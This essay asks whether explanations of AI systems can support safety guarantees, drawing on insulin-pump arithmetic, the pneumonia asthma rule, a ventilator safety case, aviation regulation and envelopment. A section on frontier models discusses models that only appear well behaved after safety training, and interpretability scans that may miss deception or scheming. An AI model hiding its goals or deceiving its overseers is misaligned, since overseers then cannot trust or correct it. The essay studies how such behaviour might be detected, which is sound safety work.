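# Whether explaining an AI system's behaviour can support safety guarantees

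## What an explanation, a justification and a guarantee each establish

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so anyone who wants to know why a program did something can, with patience, read the code. Most current AI systems are neural networks. A training process adjusts their millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses the resulting rule or can simply read it from the weights. As these systems came into use in cars, hospitals and loan offices, people began to ask that they explain their decisions and stay within safe limits. Many hope the explanations will help keep the systems within those limits.

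The law is vague about both explanations and safety guarantees. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act both call for explanations, but neither defines the word. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that no major regulatory framework quantifies the risk it will accept or provides a technical method for checking that a system stays below that level.

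An insulin pump is enough to show what each request amounts to. A sensor reads the patient's blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre, a controller turns the reading into a dose of insulin, and a motor delivers the dose. Too much insulin can push glucose low enough to kill. One afternoon the reading is 180, the pump gives 4 units, and its display shows the words "because glucose is 180". The patient's doctor wants something else, namely that for every reading from 40 to 400 the dose is at most 10 units. (The numbers are there for the arithmetic, and nobody should dose by them.)

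### Causes and excuses

An explanation describes why and how a system produced a particular output or kind of output. "Because glucose is 180" is a short explanation, a claim that the reading caused the 4-unit dose. A justification offers reasons to show that an action was right or permitted, and those reasons need not have caused the action. "The doctor's chart allows 4 units at 180" would justify the dose even if the chart had no influence on the controller's choice.

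Tajouri and colleagues make much the same distinction. For them, an explanation describes what happened in the decision process, while a justification may appeal to a norm that had no role in the system's design. A justification may also be strategic. They imagine a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company can justify this as support for the local economy, while its real motive may be to keep poorer applicants out.

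Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason (quoted in Speaks, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, 2004). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would justify the tax, but the benefit to the company explains why she introduced it, and anyone trying to predict her next budget would need to know about that benefit.

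Whether an explanation of the pump's dose is true does not depend on whether the dose is justified. If the controller ignores the sensor and gives 4 units every day at three o'clock, then on a day when the reading at three is 180, the doctor's chart justifies the dose, but the explanation "because glucose is 180" is false. If the controller does follow the sensor, but the sensor is faulty and the patient's glucose is really 90, the reading of 180 explains the dose, but the patient's actual glucose does not justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Othello, whose belief that Desdemona was unfaithful explains why he killed her, although she was faithful.

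Accounts differ on when a justification succeeds. Tajouri and colleagues hold that it succeeds when the person affected could endorse the reasons after reasoned deliberation. Muralidharan and Savulescu require an understanding of why the decision is correct. Safety needs this second, stricter standard, since a patient can be content with a dose that is about to harm them.

### What a guarantee claims

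A guarantee is a supported claim that a property holds for every case in a stated range, or fails at no more than a stated rate. Supporting such a claim requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The doctor's specification is "at every reading from 40 to 400, the dose is at most 10 units". The 10 is a bound, a limit that the outputs do not cross under stated conditions. The guarantee covers only what the specification states, so a pump that gave 10 units at a reading of 40 would meet the specification and might kill the patient.

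A proved guarantee has the form

for all x in X, P(f(x)).

Here X is the set of readings from 40 to 400, f is the controller, which turns a reading x into a dose, and P is the property of being at most 10 units. Formal verification is the attempt to prove a statement like this mathematically, under stated assumptions. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) states the verification problem for neural networks in nearly the same symbols. In practice, the software usually looks for a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes a verifier as searching for an x in X for which P fails. If the search shows that none exists, the property is proved. A single counterexample refutes it, so one reading of 320 that yields 11 units would disprove the doctor's claim.

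An ordinary test checks one input x. For this pump, there are only 361 whole-number readings from 40 to 400, so testing all of them would amount to a proof. But if the controller also takes in the past day's readings, one every five minutes, the number of possible inputs has more than 700 digits. That is too many to test, so a proof has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

A statistical guarantee is a weaker claim, that the failure rate is at most p with confidence c. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much testing such a claim requires. To support a failure rate below 1%, with less than a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is 1% or more, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. If the pump overdosed on 1% of readings, the chance of 299 clean trials in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. In general, the tester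 needs n failure-free trials such that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 1 − c. At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3/p.

One kind of guarantee can be true of a pump while the other is false. Suppose the pump overdoses at every reading above 300, and such readings make up 2 in every 1,000. It would have about a 55% chance of completing 299 random trials without a failure. The resulting certificate, "at most 1%", would be correct, but the doctor's claim would be false. With a reading and a dose every five minutes, this patient would get an overdose about four times a week.

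Ruling out rarer failures takes far more testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure for airliners as about one in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

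Statistical claims also depend on the sample. Kaur requires that the trials be roughly independent and that the test inputs resemble those the system will meet in use. That resemblance can easily be lost. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that may complete a million safe miles, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. A pump tested on adults at rest has the same problem when a feverish child wears it. Dalrymple and colleagues still count a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation as a guarantee, alongside a proof for all inputs. A large practical advantage of statistical guarantees is that they can be obtained without access to the model's internals. In the scheme that Levy and Perl propose, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability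 and the range of inputs, and a sampling method then estimates the failure rate without such access. Their method covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks.

### Three gaps

The explanation "because glucose is 180" falls short of the guarantee "at most 10 units for every reading from 40 to 400" in three ways, and fixing one does not fix the others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The explanation for the three o'clock pump is plausible but unfaithful. It also fits a warning in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) that an explanation can be sensible and objectively correct but still unfaithful, because the model reached the same answer another way. To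 catch this, someone would have to change the reading to 120, leave the clock alone, and see whether the dose changes, since rereading the display would not reveal it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) insists on checks like this, which can refute the explanation, and adds that faithfulness, and therefore the result of a check, is a matter of degree. For large models, researchers have to rely on indirect measures, which can disagree.

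The explanation also covers only one dose. Suppose the controller does respond to glucose and the reading of 180 did produce the 4 units. The rule for the dose could still be either (glucose − 100)/20 or glucose/45, since both give 4 units at 180. At 400 the first gives 15 units, which breaks the doctor's limit, and the second gives just under 9, which keeps to it. The explanation on the display is equally true of both rules. Tajouri and colleagues would call it a local explanation, meaning one that concerns a single output, as opposed to a global one about the behaviour of the whole system. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from aviation, rail and the car industry, treats every explanation as having a scope, the conditions under which it is valid, and in this case the scope is one afternoon.

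An explanation does not by itself enforce a safe dose. The reading is 320, the pump gives 11 units, and the display shows "because glucose is 320". This explanation may be perfectly faithful, and may even include the full rule for every reading, but the patient still gets 11 units because nothing connects the text on the display to the motor. For an explanation to prevent a harmful dose, some person or device has to read it before the insulin goes in, recognise the dose as harmful, and be able to stop it.

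### A limit with no explanation, and an explanation that exposes a fault

A guarantee can also hold without an explanation. For example, a simple device called a clamp could sit between the controller and the motor, passing on any dose up to 10 units and cutting anything larger down to 10. The smaller of the controller's number and 10 is never more than 10, so the doctor's claim holds for every reading. This proof does not involve glucose, but it assumes that the clamp works and that the controller has no other way to reach the motor. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this general arrangement, in which a simpler component guards the AI, because they think the near-complete understanding that engineers demand of critical parts is out of reach for machine learning. A clamped pump may still dose badly within the 10-unit limit, and nobody will know why.

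An explanation can help establish a guarantee if it is good enough. Suppose the manufacturer publishes the controller's whole rule, and the rule is faithful: dose = (glucose − 100)/20, and never below zero. The dose never falls as glucose rises, so the largest dose comes at the top of the range, where (400 − 100)/20 is 15. A reader can now work out that the pump breaks the doctor's limit at every reading above 300. The rule also supports a guarantee of at most 15 units, though the doctor would not accept it. The calculation works only because the explanation covers every reading, matches the computation exactly, and is simple enough for a person to find its maximum. Publishing the rule does not change the pump, which will go on giving 15 units at 400 until somebody alters the rule or fits a clamp.

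### The explanations on offer, and where they would go

Real systems seldom come with a published rule, so researchers look for explanations in other ways. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied after the model's decision and separate from the process that produced it. One such method, LIME, makes small changes to an input, records how the output responds, and fits a simple formula to the results. For the pump, it might try readings close to 180, and the formula would describe the pump's behaviour near that value but perhaps not elsewhere. An interpretable model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, is simple enough that a person can read its decision rule directly. Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network through its internal features and computations. If a network ran the pump, researchers might look for the parts that track glucose and trace how they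 set the dose. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action. If a language model ran the pump, it might write a few lines about the reading and the target before it named a dose, and a person or a second program could read them first.

Any of these might be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the structure as a hierarchy in which a main claim rests on smaller claims, and those ultimately rest on observations, measurements or experiments. For the pump, the main claim might be that no single dose will endanger this patient at home. The smaller claims would be that the sensor is accurate, that no dose exceeds 10 units, and that this patient can tolerate 10 units at any reading the pump is likely to act on.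 The clamp and its one-line proof support the claim about the dose limit. An explanation that guarantees nothing could still support a different claim, for instance that the controller responds to glucose and not to the clock.

There are four main positions on how far explanations can support a safety case. The first is that explanations are themselves safety evidence, because people can judge and correct a system better when they know how it works. The second is that limits should be imposed from outside the system, as with the clamp, and that no explanation is needed. The third is that the system should be proved to meet its specification, or that models should be simple enough to be proved safe. The fourth is that the system should justify each action before taking it, and act only if the justification passes a check. The disagreement is about whether explanations are true of the system,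 whether they can be extended to all inputs, and whether they help anyone catch unsafe behaviour.

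## The case for explanations as safety evidence

The doctor's limit of 10 units allows insulin even at a glucose reading of 40, which is dangerously low and means the patient needs sugar. A pump that follows the rule glucose/45 keeps to the limit but gives almost a full unit at that reading. A doctor who read the rule would probably notice this in a minute or two, even without having thought to forbid it beforehand.

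The main argument for counting explanations as safety evidence is that they help people judge safety when they cannot fully measure it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that engineers can measure accuracy and optimise for it, but often cannot reduce safety to a number. For example, nobody may be able to list every test that a partly self-driving car should pass. If people can see how the car reaches its decisions, they can compare those decisions with goals they have not written down.

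Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty from incompleteness, their term for something missing from the problem statement. Engineers can put a margin of error on an uncertain estimate, such as a missile's position, and calculate with it, but they cannot do this for an incompleteness. One example in Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper is a clinical system designed to control cholesterol that ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. More cholesterol readings would make the system more precise without exposing the omission, but a list of the factors it uses might prompt a doctor to ask why adherence is missing.

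They think a system does not need explaining if its mistakes have minor consequences, or if long study and use have led people to trust it despite its imperfections. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of their examples. The need for explanation also depends on how much the specification leaves out. An engineer can check a fixed list of sensor inputs that might send a car 10 centimetres off the road, but has no such list to check for "safe urban driving".

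Whether explanations help people find what a specification missed is an empirical question. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore want researchers to test explanations in real use, for example by counting the errors that doctors catch when using them, and to compare the results with those from human-written explanations. In a cheaper test, people see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output.

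### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from a project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described in 2015. The project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate candidates. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

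The team was also trying a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk of dying fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

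Ordinary testing would not have exposed the fault, because the test patients came from the same records and had received the same care. Rating asthmatics as low-risk improves a model's score on those records. A statistical guarantee would not have helped either, because following the model's advice would have changed the treatment that produced the good outcomes.

The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they still decided not to use the networks on real patients because they could not tell what else needed removing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home as well. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find its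 weight on asthma and change it by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it into a risk score, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ gives the joint contribution of two features. Because the model only adds these terms together, a doctor can look at each of the 56 terms as a separate graph. An expert who finds a bad term can delete it or redraw its graph.

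The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. The researchers suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. The model lost little or no accuracy by being readable in this case. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, an opaque method.

This is good evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous rule that improves test scores. But the discovery depended on somebody knowing that asthma makes pneumonia worse. If the records had contained a fault that no doctor found odd, people could have read the graphs and approved them. People also found the rule by reading the model directly, so the example provides little evidence about explanations that researchers construct afterwards for an opaque network.

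### A safety case for taking patients off ventilators

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) examines which parts of a safety case explanations could support, using an opaque neural network that predicts when intensive-care patients are ready to come off a mechanical ventilator. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to reinsert it urgently, and leaving it in too long prolongs the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing the tube. As written, the requirement includes no number of hours or error rate, so a verifier would have nothing to prove.

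Jia and colleagues go through development in order, starting with data collection, when typical cases (prototypes) can help developers see what a large dataset contains. Developers then have to weigh performance against readability when they choose a type of model. In this study, an opaque convolutional neural network reached an AUC of 0.923, against 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree, so the researchers chose the network and explained it with post-hoc methods.

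During training, the researchers used explanations to decide whether the data should include patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours. Doctors had possibly removed the tube too early in these cases, and a network that learned from them might repeat the mistake. The researchers trained one network with these cases and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that the patient needed to stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient would be ready to come off it within the hour.

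To find out why, they used influence functions, which estimate how each training case affects the error on a particular test case:

influence of z on z_test = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, a measure of the network's error on one case. ∇L describes how the loss changes as the network's weights change, and H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. A positive result means that giving training patient z more weight would increase the error on the test patient. The formula saves the researchers from retraining the network once for every patient they might leave out. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were failed extubations, and among the failed cases with a large influence, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers therefore excluded them all. The influence scores behind this decision concern only one test patient, though the decision may well have been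 right.

The researchers used DeepLIFT to check which features the finished network relied on. DeepLIFT compares each artificial neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input and divides the difference among the input features. On average, the most influential feature was how sedated or agitated the patient was, followed by the proportion of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age had little influence. The ranking fitted clinicians' views and a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilators. Such agreement is reassuring, but it can miss a fault like the asthma rule. Doctors expect asthma to matter in pneumonia, so they would not object to seeing it ranked high, and a ranking by size of influence would not show that the influence ran in the wrong direction.

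The researchers also looked at counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient that would change the prediction. The network gave one 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means staying on the ventilator. A search program found three counterfactuals for her that scored below 0.5, each with at least five features changed, including the ventilator's mode and the result of a breathing trial. Jia and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness, since the program had to change several features to reverse the advice. However, the program could have missed a smaller change, and they acknowledge that one patient is not enough.

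Their safety argument puts this evidence in its place:

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence in the study | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant | None | The whole claim |
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | AUC scores | Nothing listed |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Other training choices |
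| The software works correctly and repeatably | None | The whole claim |
| The network predicts well | AUC scores | Nothing listed |
| The network relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT ranking, checked by clinicians | Nothing listed |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Other patients |

Explanations support three of the seven claims. Jia and colleagues see no role for them in showing that the software works correctly, which they leave to established software engineering. They also say the evidence would not justify using the network on patients, and that regulators would often want clinical trials first.

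Three of the same researchers, with Zoe Porter, argue in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) that post-hoc methods describe what a model does but do not justify it. If a network gives heavy weight to sedation, it does so because that weighting produced accurate results in training. Only people can judge whether sedation is a good reason to leave a tube in. The researchers also warn that explanations that look more rigorous than they are will create unwarranted trust. In a safety case, that could make a weak claim look settled.

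### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation engineers have long had to explain their designs. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional methods assume that a designer can explain all of a system's design, an assumption that does not easily extend to a system that learned its task. The FAA still holds the designer responsible for showing that the system is acceptable. Even collision avoidance, which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed among the systems that need no explanation, now uses risk models that the FAA describes as products of machine learning.

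The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a colleague. Pilots need to understand the modes and malfunctions of the equipment, and the FAA thinks they will be less safe if they imagine they can reason or negotiate with it.

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pairs explainability with what it calls learning assurance. This is the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the system meets its requirements and can handle data it has not seen before. EASA says explanations for engineers and certifiers should help them connect inputs with outputs, find bias, and identify regions of the input space where the model performs badly. These explanations should also help investigators after an accident. Pilots and air traffic controllers need different explanations, which help them anticipate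 what the system will do and understand its decisions in the time they have.

In its concept paper, EASA makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides. But learning assurance may still leave a neural network too opaque, and EASA expects explanations to help address this. A company seeking approval has to identify who needs explanations, why they need them, and which methods will meet those needs. At a minimum, the explanations should help detect remaining bias and show that the system has no unintended behaviours.

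Several of EASA's explainability objectives are monitoring requirements. The system must indicate the level of confidence in an output and check that its inputs and outputs stay within specified limits. The company must also provide a way to record operational data. These functions don't describe how a network reached a decision, but a certifier can test them far more easily than a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the network's output.

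EASA does not treat explanations as enough to allow AI in the most critical equipment. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, it will at first exclude learned components from the two highest criticality levels for aircraft. It also asks for separate measures against the risk that remains when a system cannot be fully explained. This caution is consistent with the 2021 certification white paper by Delseny and colleagues, which noted a lack of methods for showing that an explanation is correct. EASA's definition of explainability requires the information to be reliable, but its 2024 paper offers particular methods only as illustrations and leaves better ones to future research.

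EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into formal rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it says respond to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a new draft of the concept paper for comment. The draft extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations where the human user is remote or absent. By September 2026, EASA was telling other aviation authorities that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, which leaves much to judgement.

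In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on the proposed specifications, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA's comments in the article are milder. It wants operators to understand a system's limits well enough to intervene safely, and it plans a second proposal to link the general framework to existing aviation rules.

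### Explanations for the most capable models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, can write code, give medical advice and carry out tasks online, so a specification can miss far more than it could for a ventilator model, which has one task. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers should learn to see inside such models before they become much more powerful. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, and set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems this way by 2027.

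Amodei compared the scan to a test set, the examples that developers hold back from training so that a model cannot learn the answers. Safety training rewards good behaviour, so a model might learn only to appear well behaved. The scan can provide an independent check for this, but only if developers do not train the model to pass it.

Neel Nanda, who then led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubted that such a check would ever be dependable enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current methods recover only part of what a network computes, and with errors. A search may therefore miss deception, which is a serious objection to any safety case that relies on a search finding none. But Nanda thought behavioural tests could not provide high reliability either, and he recommended combining several imperfect methods, including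 interpretability.

How much an extra layer adds depends on whether the layers fail in the same cases. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models and an interpretability check misses 30%. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for future models.) If the misses are unrelated, only 3% of deceptive models get past both. If the check also misses every model that the tests miss, 10% get past both, the same as with the tests alone. There is reason to expect some independence, because an interpretability check looks at the network's internals, which might still show signs of deception in a model that has learned to behave well in tests. Nobody knows how much independence to expect.

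Whoever decides on a release also has to understand what a clean scan shows. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that decision-makers should have to show that they understand what they are approving. A good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming less true, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now produce documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them.

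Their remedy has two parts. The first is a written account of why the available understanding is good enough. It has to show that the argument is coherent, supported by evidence and consistent with outside sources. The account may include simplifications if they are true enough for the decision. This is easier to achieve than near-complete understanding, which, as Bloomfield and Rushby argued, is not attainable for machine learning.

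The other part is a personal statement by the decision-maker, written as a small safety case with the main claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". It covers the decision, how the decision-maker has framed it, the system in its setting and the argument that the system is safe. The decision-maker must be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues add that, for a highly advanced system, knowing that nobody understands it may be useful in itself.

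They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They considered the risk of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own. For this they built on a safety case that Google DeepMind had already published, though they say developers do not currently supply such cases for customers to use. Working through the method led them to change the system and its safety argument as well as the decision, because they could sometimes close a gap in understanding by changing what they were trying to understand. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

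## The case for limits set from outside, with no explanation needed

The clamp on the insulin pump limits every dose to at most 10 units, whether or not anyone understands how the controller chooses a dose. Some philosophers, engineers and doctors would take this approach to AI systems in general, restricting what a system can do, testing how well it does its job, and accepting that its inner workings may stay opaque. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they understand what they approve. Supporters of outside limits also expect people to know a good deal, but mostly about where the system will operate and what it can do there.

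### Putting a machine in an envelope

In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot's arm or tool can reach. Factories mark it with stripes on the floor and keep people out. This simplifies the robot's surroundings, as Asatiani, Malo and colleagues explain in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A robot needs a suitable response to every situation it can meet, and far fewer situations arise when no people are around.

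The philosopher Luciano Floridi applied the idea to machines in general, using the dishwasher as an example. A humanoid robot would wash dishes badly at a kitchen sink, but a much simpler machine does it well inside a closed box that suits it. Robbins (2019) adds in *AI and the path to envelopment* that the robot might scour a nonstick pan or wash a tablet computer that it mistook for a plate. Its task would also be vague, since "wash dishes" might or might not include fetching them from other rooms and sweeping up broken ones.

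Robbins takes the envelopes Floridi used to explain why some machines succeed and uses them to decide which machines are acceptable. He thinks people can accept an opaque machine if they know five things about it: its training data, boundaries, inputs, function and outputs. The boundaries are the situations the machine will meet. For a robot vacuum cleaner they are one floor of a home, which the owner can inspect for hazards beforehand, but a robot that guides blind people outdoors could meet almost anything. The inputs are the combinations of data that the machine's sensors and data feeds deliver. The function is the machine's job, and the outputs are all the things it can do while doing that job. For example, a car's function is to get from one place to another, and its outputs include every turn, swerve and acceleration.

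Robbins's main example is a program that classifies moles. It was trained on photographs of moles, takes one photograph as input, and can answer only "malignant" or "not malignant". Nobody can say how it decides, but Robbins thinks no explanation is needed because it outperforms dermatologists, who also struggle to put into words what a malignant mole looks like. Knowing the training data also helps expose a fault. Most of the photographs came from fair-skinned patients, and the program does worse on darker skin. A clinic that knows this can test the program on dark-skinned patients first, or not use it on them. An explanation of a single diagnosis could easily have missed the problem, because the program does not use skin colour as a reason for its answers.

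Robbins treats the program's mistakes as mild, since the answer "malignant" leads only to a biopsy. But a wrong "not malignant" can do more harm, because a patient with a melanoma may go home. He makes a similar argument about a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster. If it misses one, he says, the caller is no worse off than without it. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might stop listening for heart attacks themselves and wait for the program. A list of a machine's outputs does not show how people will change their behaviour in response.

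If an AI system's outputs are harmless enough, its inputs hardly matter. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, can only make legal Go moves, and Robbins points out that this would still be true if it took in live video from cameras all over the world. Walls can also keep people safe from a machine whose outputs are dangerous. A machine with spinning blades and swinging hammers would be acceptable in the arena of a robot-fighting show, even if nobody knew anything else about it.

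Driverless cars have neither protection, since their inputs are open-ended and their outputs can kill. To put one in a proper envelope, a city would have to ban pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers from its roads and fit the signs with transmitters. Robbins thinks it is unethical to use a machine if its envelope is that hard to build. He also warns that an envelope can be bad in itself, because it may force people to arrange their lives around machines.

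Asatiani and colleagues studied a public-sector organisation that used envelopes to deploy opaque models. The organisation set clear boundaries for the models, chose their training data carefully and controlled their inputs and outputs. The researchers concluded that success depended on the staff and their working arrangements as well as on the technology. Someone has to maintain the envelope and adjust it when the system meets a new kind of problem.

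### Are explanations redundant?

In a second paper, *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to the rule, found in many companies' and institutions' AI principles, that AI must be able to explain itself. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He would ask his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly began to dance. By the same standard, a bank owes an explanation to someone whose loan application it rejects, but not for flagging a suspicious card payment, which the customer can simply confirm.

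Robbins then argues that explanations are of no use even for the loan. An explanation is meant to let a person check that the system decided for acceptable reasons, so the person must already know which reasons are acceptable. But a programmer who knows them can write them into an ordinary program, and the bank no longer needs machine learning. Robbins imagines a system that rejects one applicant for being short and living in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and accepts another for having low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. A bank employee would throw out the first decision and approve the second. Since the employee already knows that debt, savings, income and rent are the right things to look at, Robbins would have the bank program those in directly. He would limit opaque machine learning to decisions that need no explanation.

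People can recognise a bad reason without a full list of good ones, contrary to what the argument assumes. The employee can reject height as a reason knowing only that it has nothing to do with repaying a loan, even with no settled opinion about seasonal work or a recent divorce. In the real case of the asthma rule, doctors could see that the rule was dangerous because they knew one fact about asthma, though that fact would not have enabled them to write a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia.

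Even a complete list of good reasons isn't enough to write a program, because somebody still has to decide how much each reason counts and how the reasons combine. With 20 yes-or-no factors there are more than a million combinations, and a bank might approve of all 20 factors without knowing what to do in most of those cases. *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability* (Patil and Heinrichs, 2022) describes how an earlier generation of AI had this difficulty when its builders tried to turn experts' knowledge into written rules, because the experts found it hard to describe how they made decisions. A bank can instead let a learning system find the weights and use explanations to check that the system doesn't rely on any forbidden factor.

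Robbins does consider a reason that nobody has listed. A diagnostic program might report that it relied on a very specific eye colour, and no doctor could say whether that was sensible. He would have researchers investigate and, if eye colour does predict the disease, add it to an ordinary program. He thinks the explanation would then have contributed to medical knowledge without justifying the diagnosis. That seems right, but the doctor can also protect the patient by holding off treatment until the researchers have finished.

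His argument is much stronger against using explanations to approve decisions than against using them to stop decisions, because an employee needs to recognise only one bad reason to stop a loan. If the employee reads the reasons and finds nothing wrong, the decision is only as sound as the employee's knowledge of what could be wrong. To approve the loan from the reasons alone, the employee would need something close to the full list, with the weights.

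### Testing in place of understanding

Knowing Robbins's five things does not show that a machine works. He says that an enveloped machine may be "spectacularly bad" at its job. Supporters of outside limits therefore also rely on validation, or testing a system on the task it will perform.

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from coming back, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped early because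 more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. The argument is that if theories about treatments can fail so badly, doctors should judge an AI system as they judge a drug, by its results in trials for a stated use.

Supporters of this view can interpret the asthma rule differently. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. The danger came from using its predictions to decide who could do without that care, a use nobody had tested. On this account, the hospital needed a rule against untested uses more than it needed a readable model. This is a fair point, but a trial of the model as a guide to admissions would have exposed the fault by sending some asthmatics home, whereas the researchers found it by reading the rule, without risking anyone.

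Some critics think explanations can make matters worse. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises an article by Babic and colleagues, who say that explanations of opaque medical models produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Researchers could settle that disagreement with trials too. Not all sceptics want to give up explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, recommends them for auditing systems and catching their flaws and biases.

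Validation also has to measure the property being claimed. According to the editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, accurate prediction and benefit to patients are separate properties, and evidence of one does not replace a test of the other. For example, an AUC of 0.92 on old records is evidence that a model predicts accurately, but its benefit to patients would still have to be tested.

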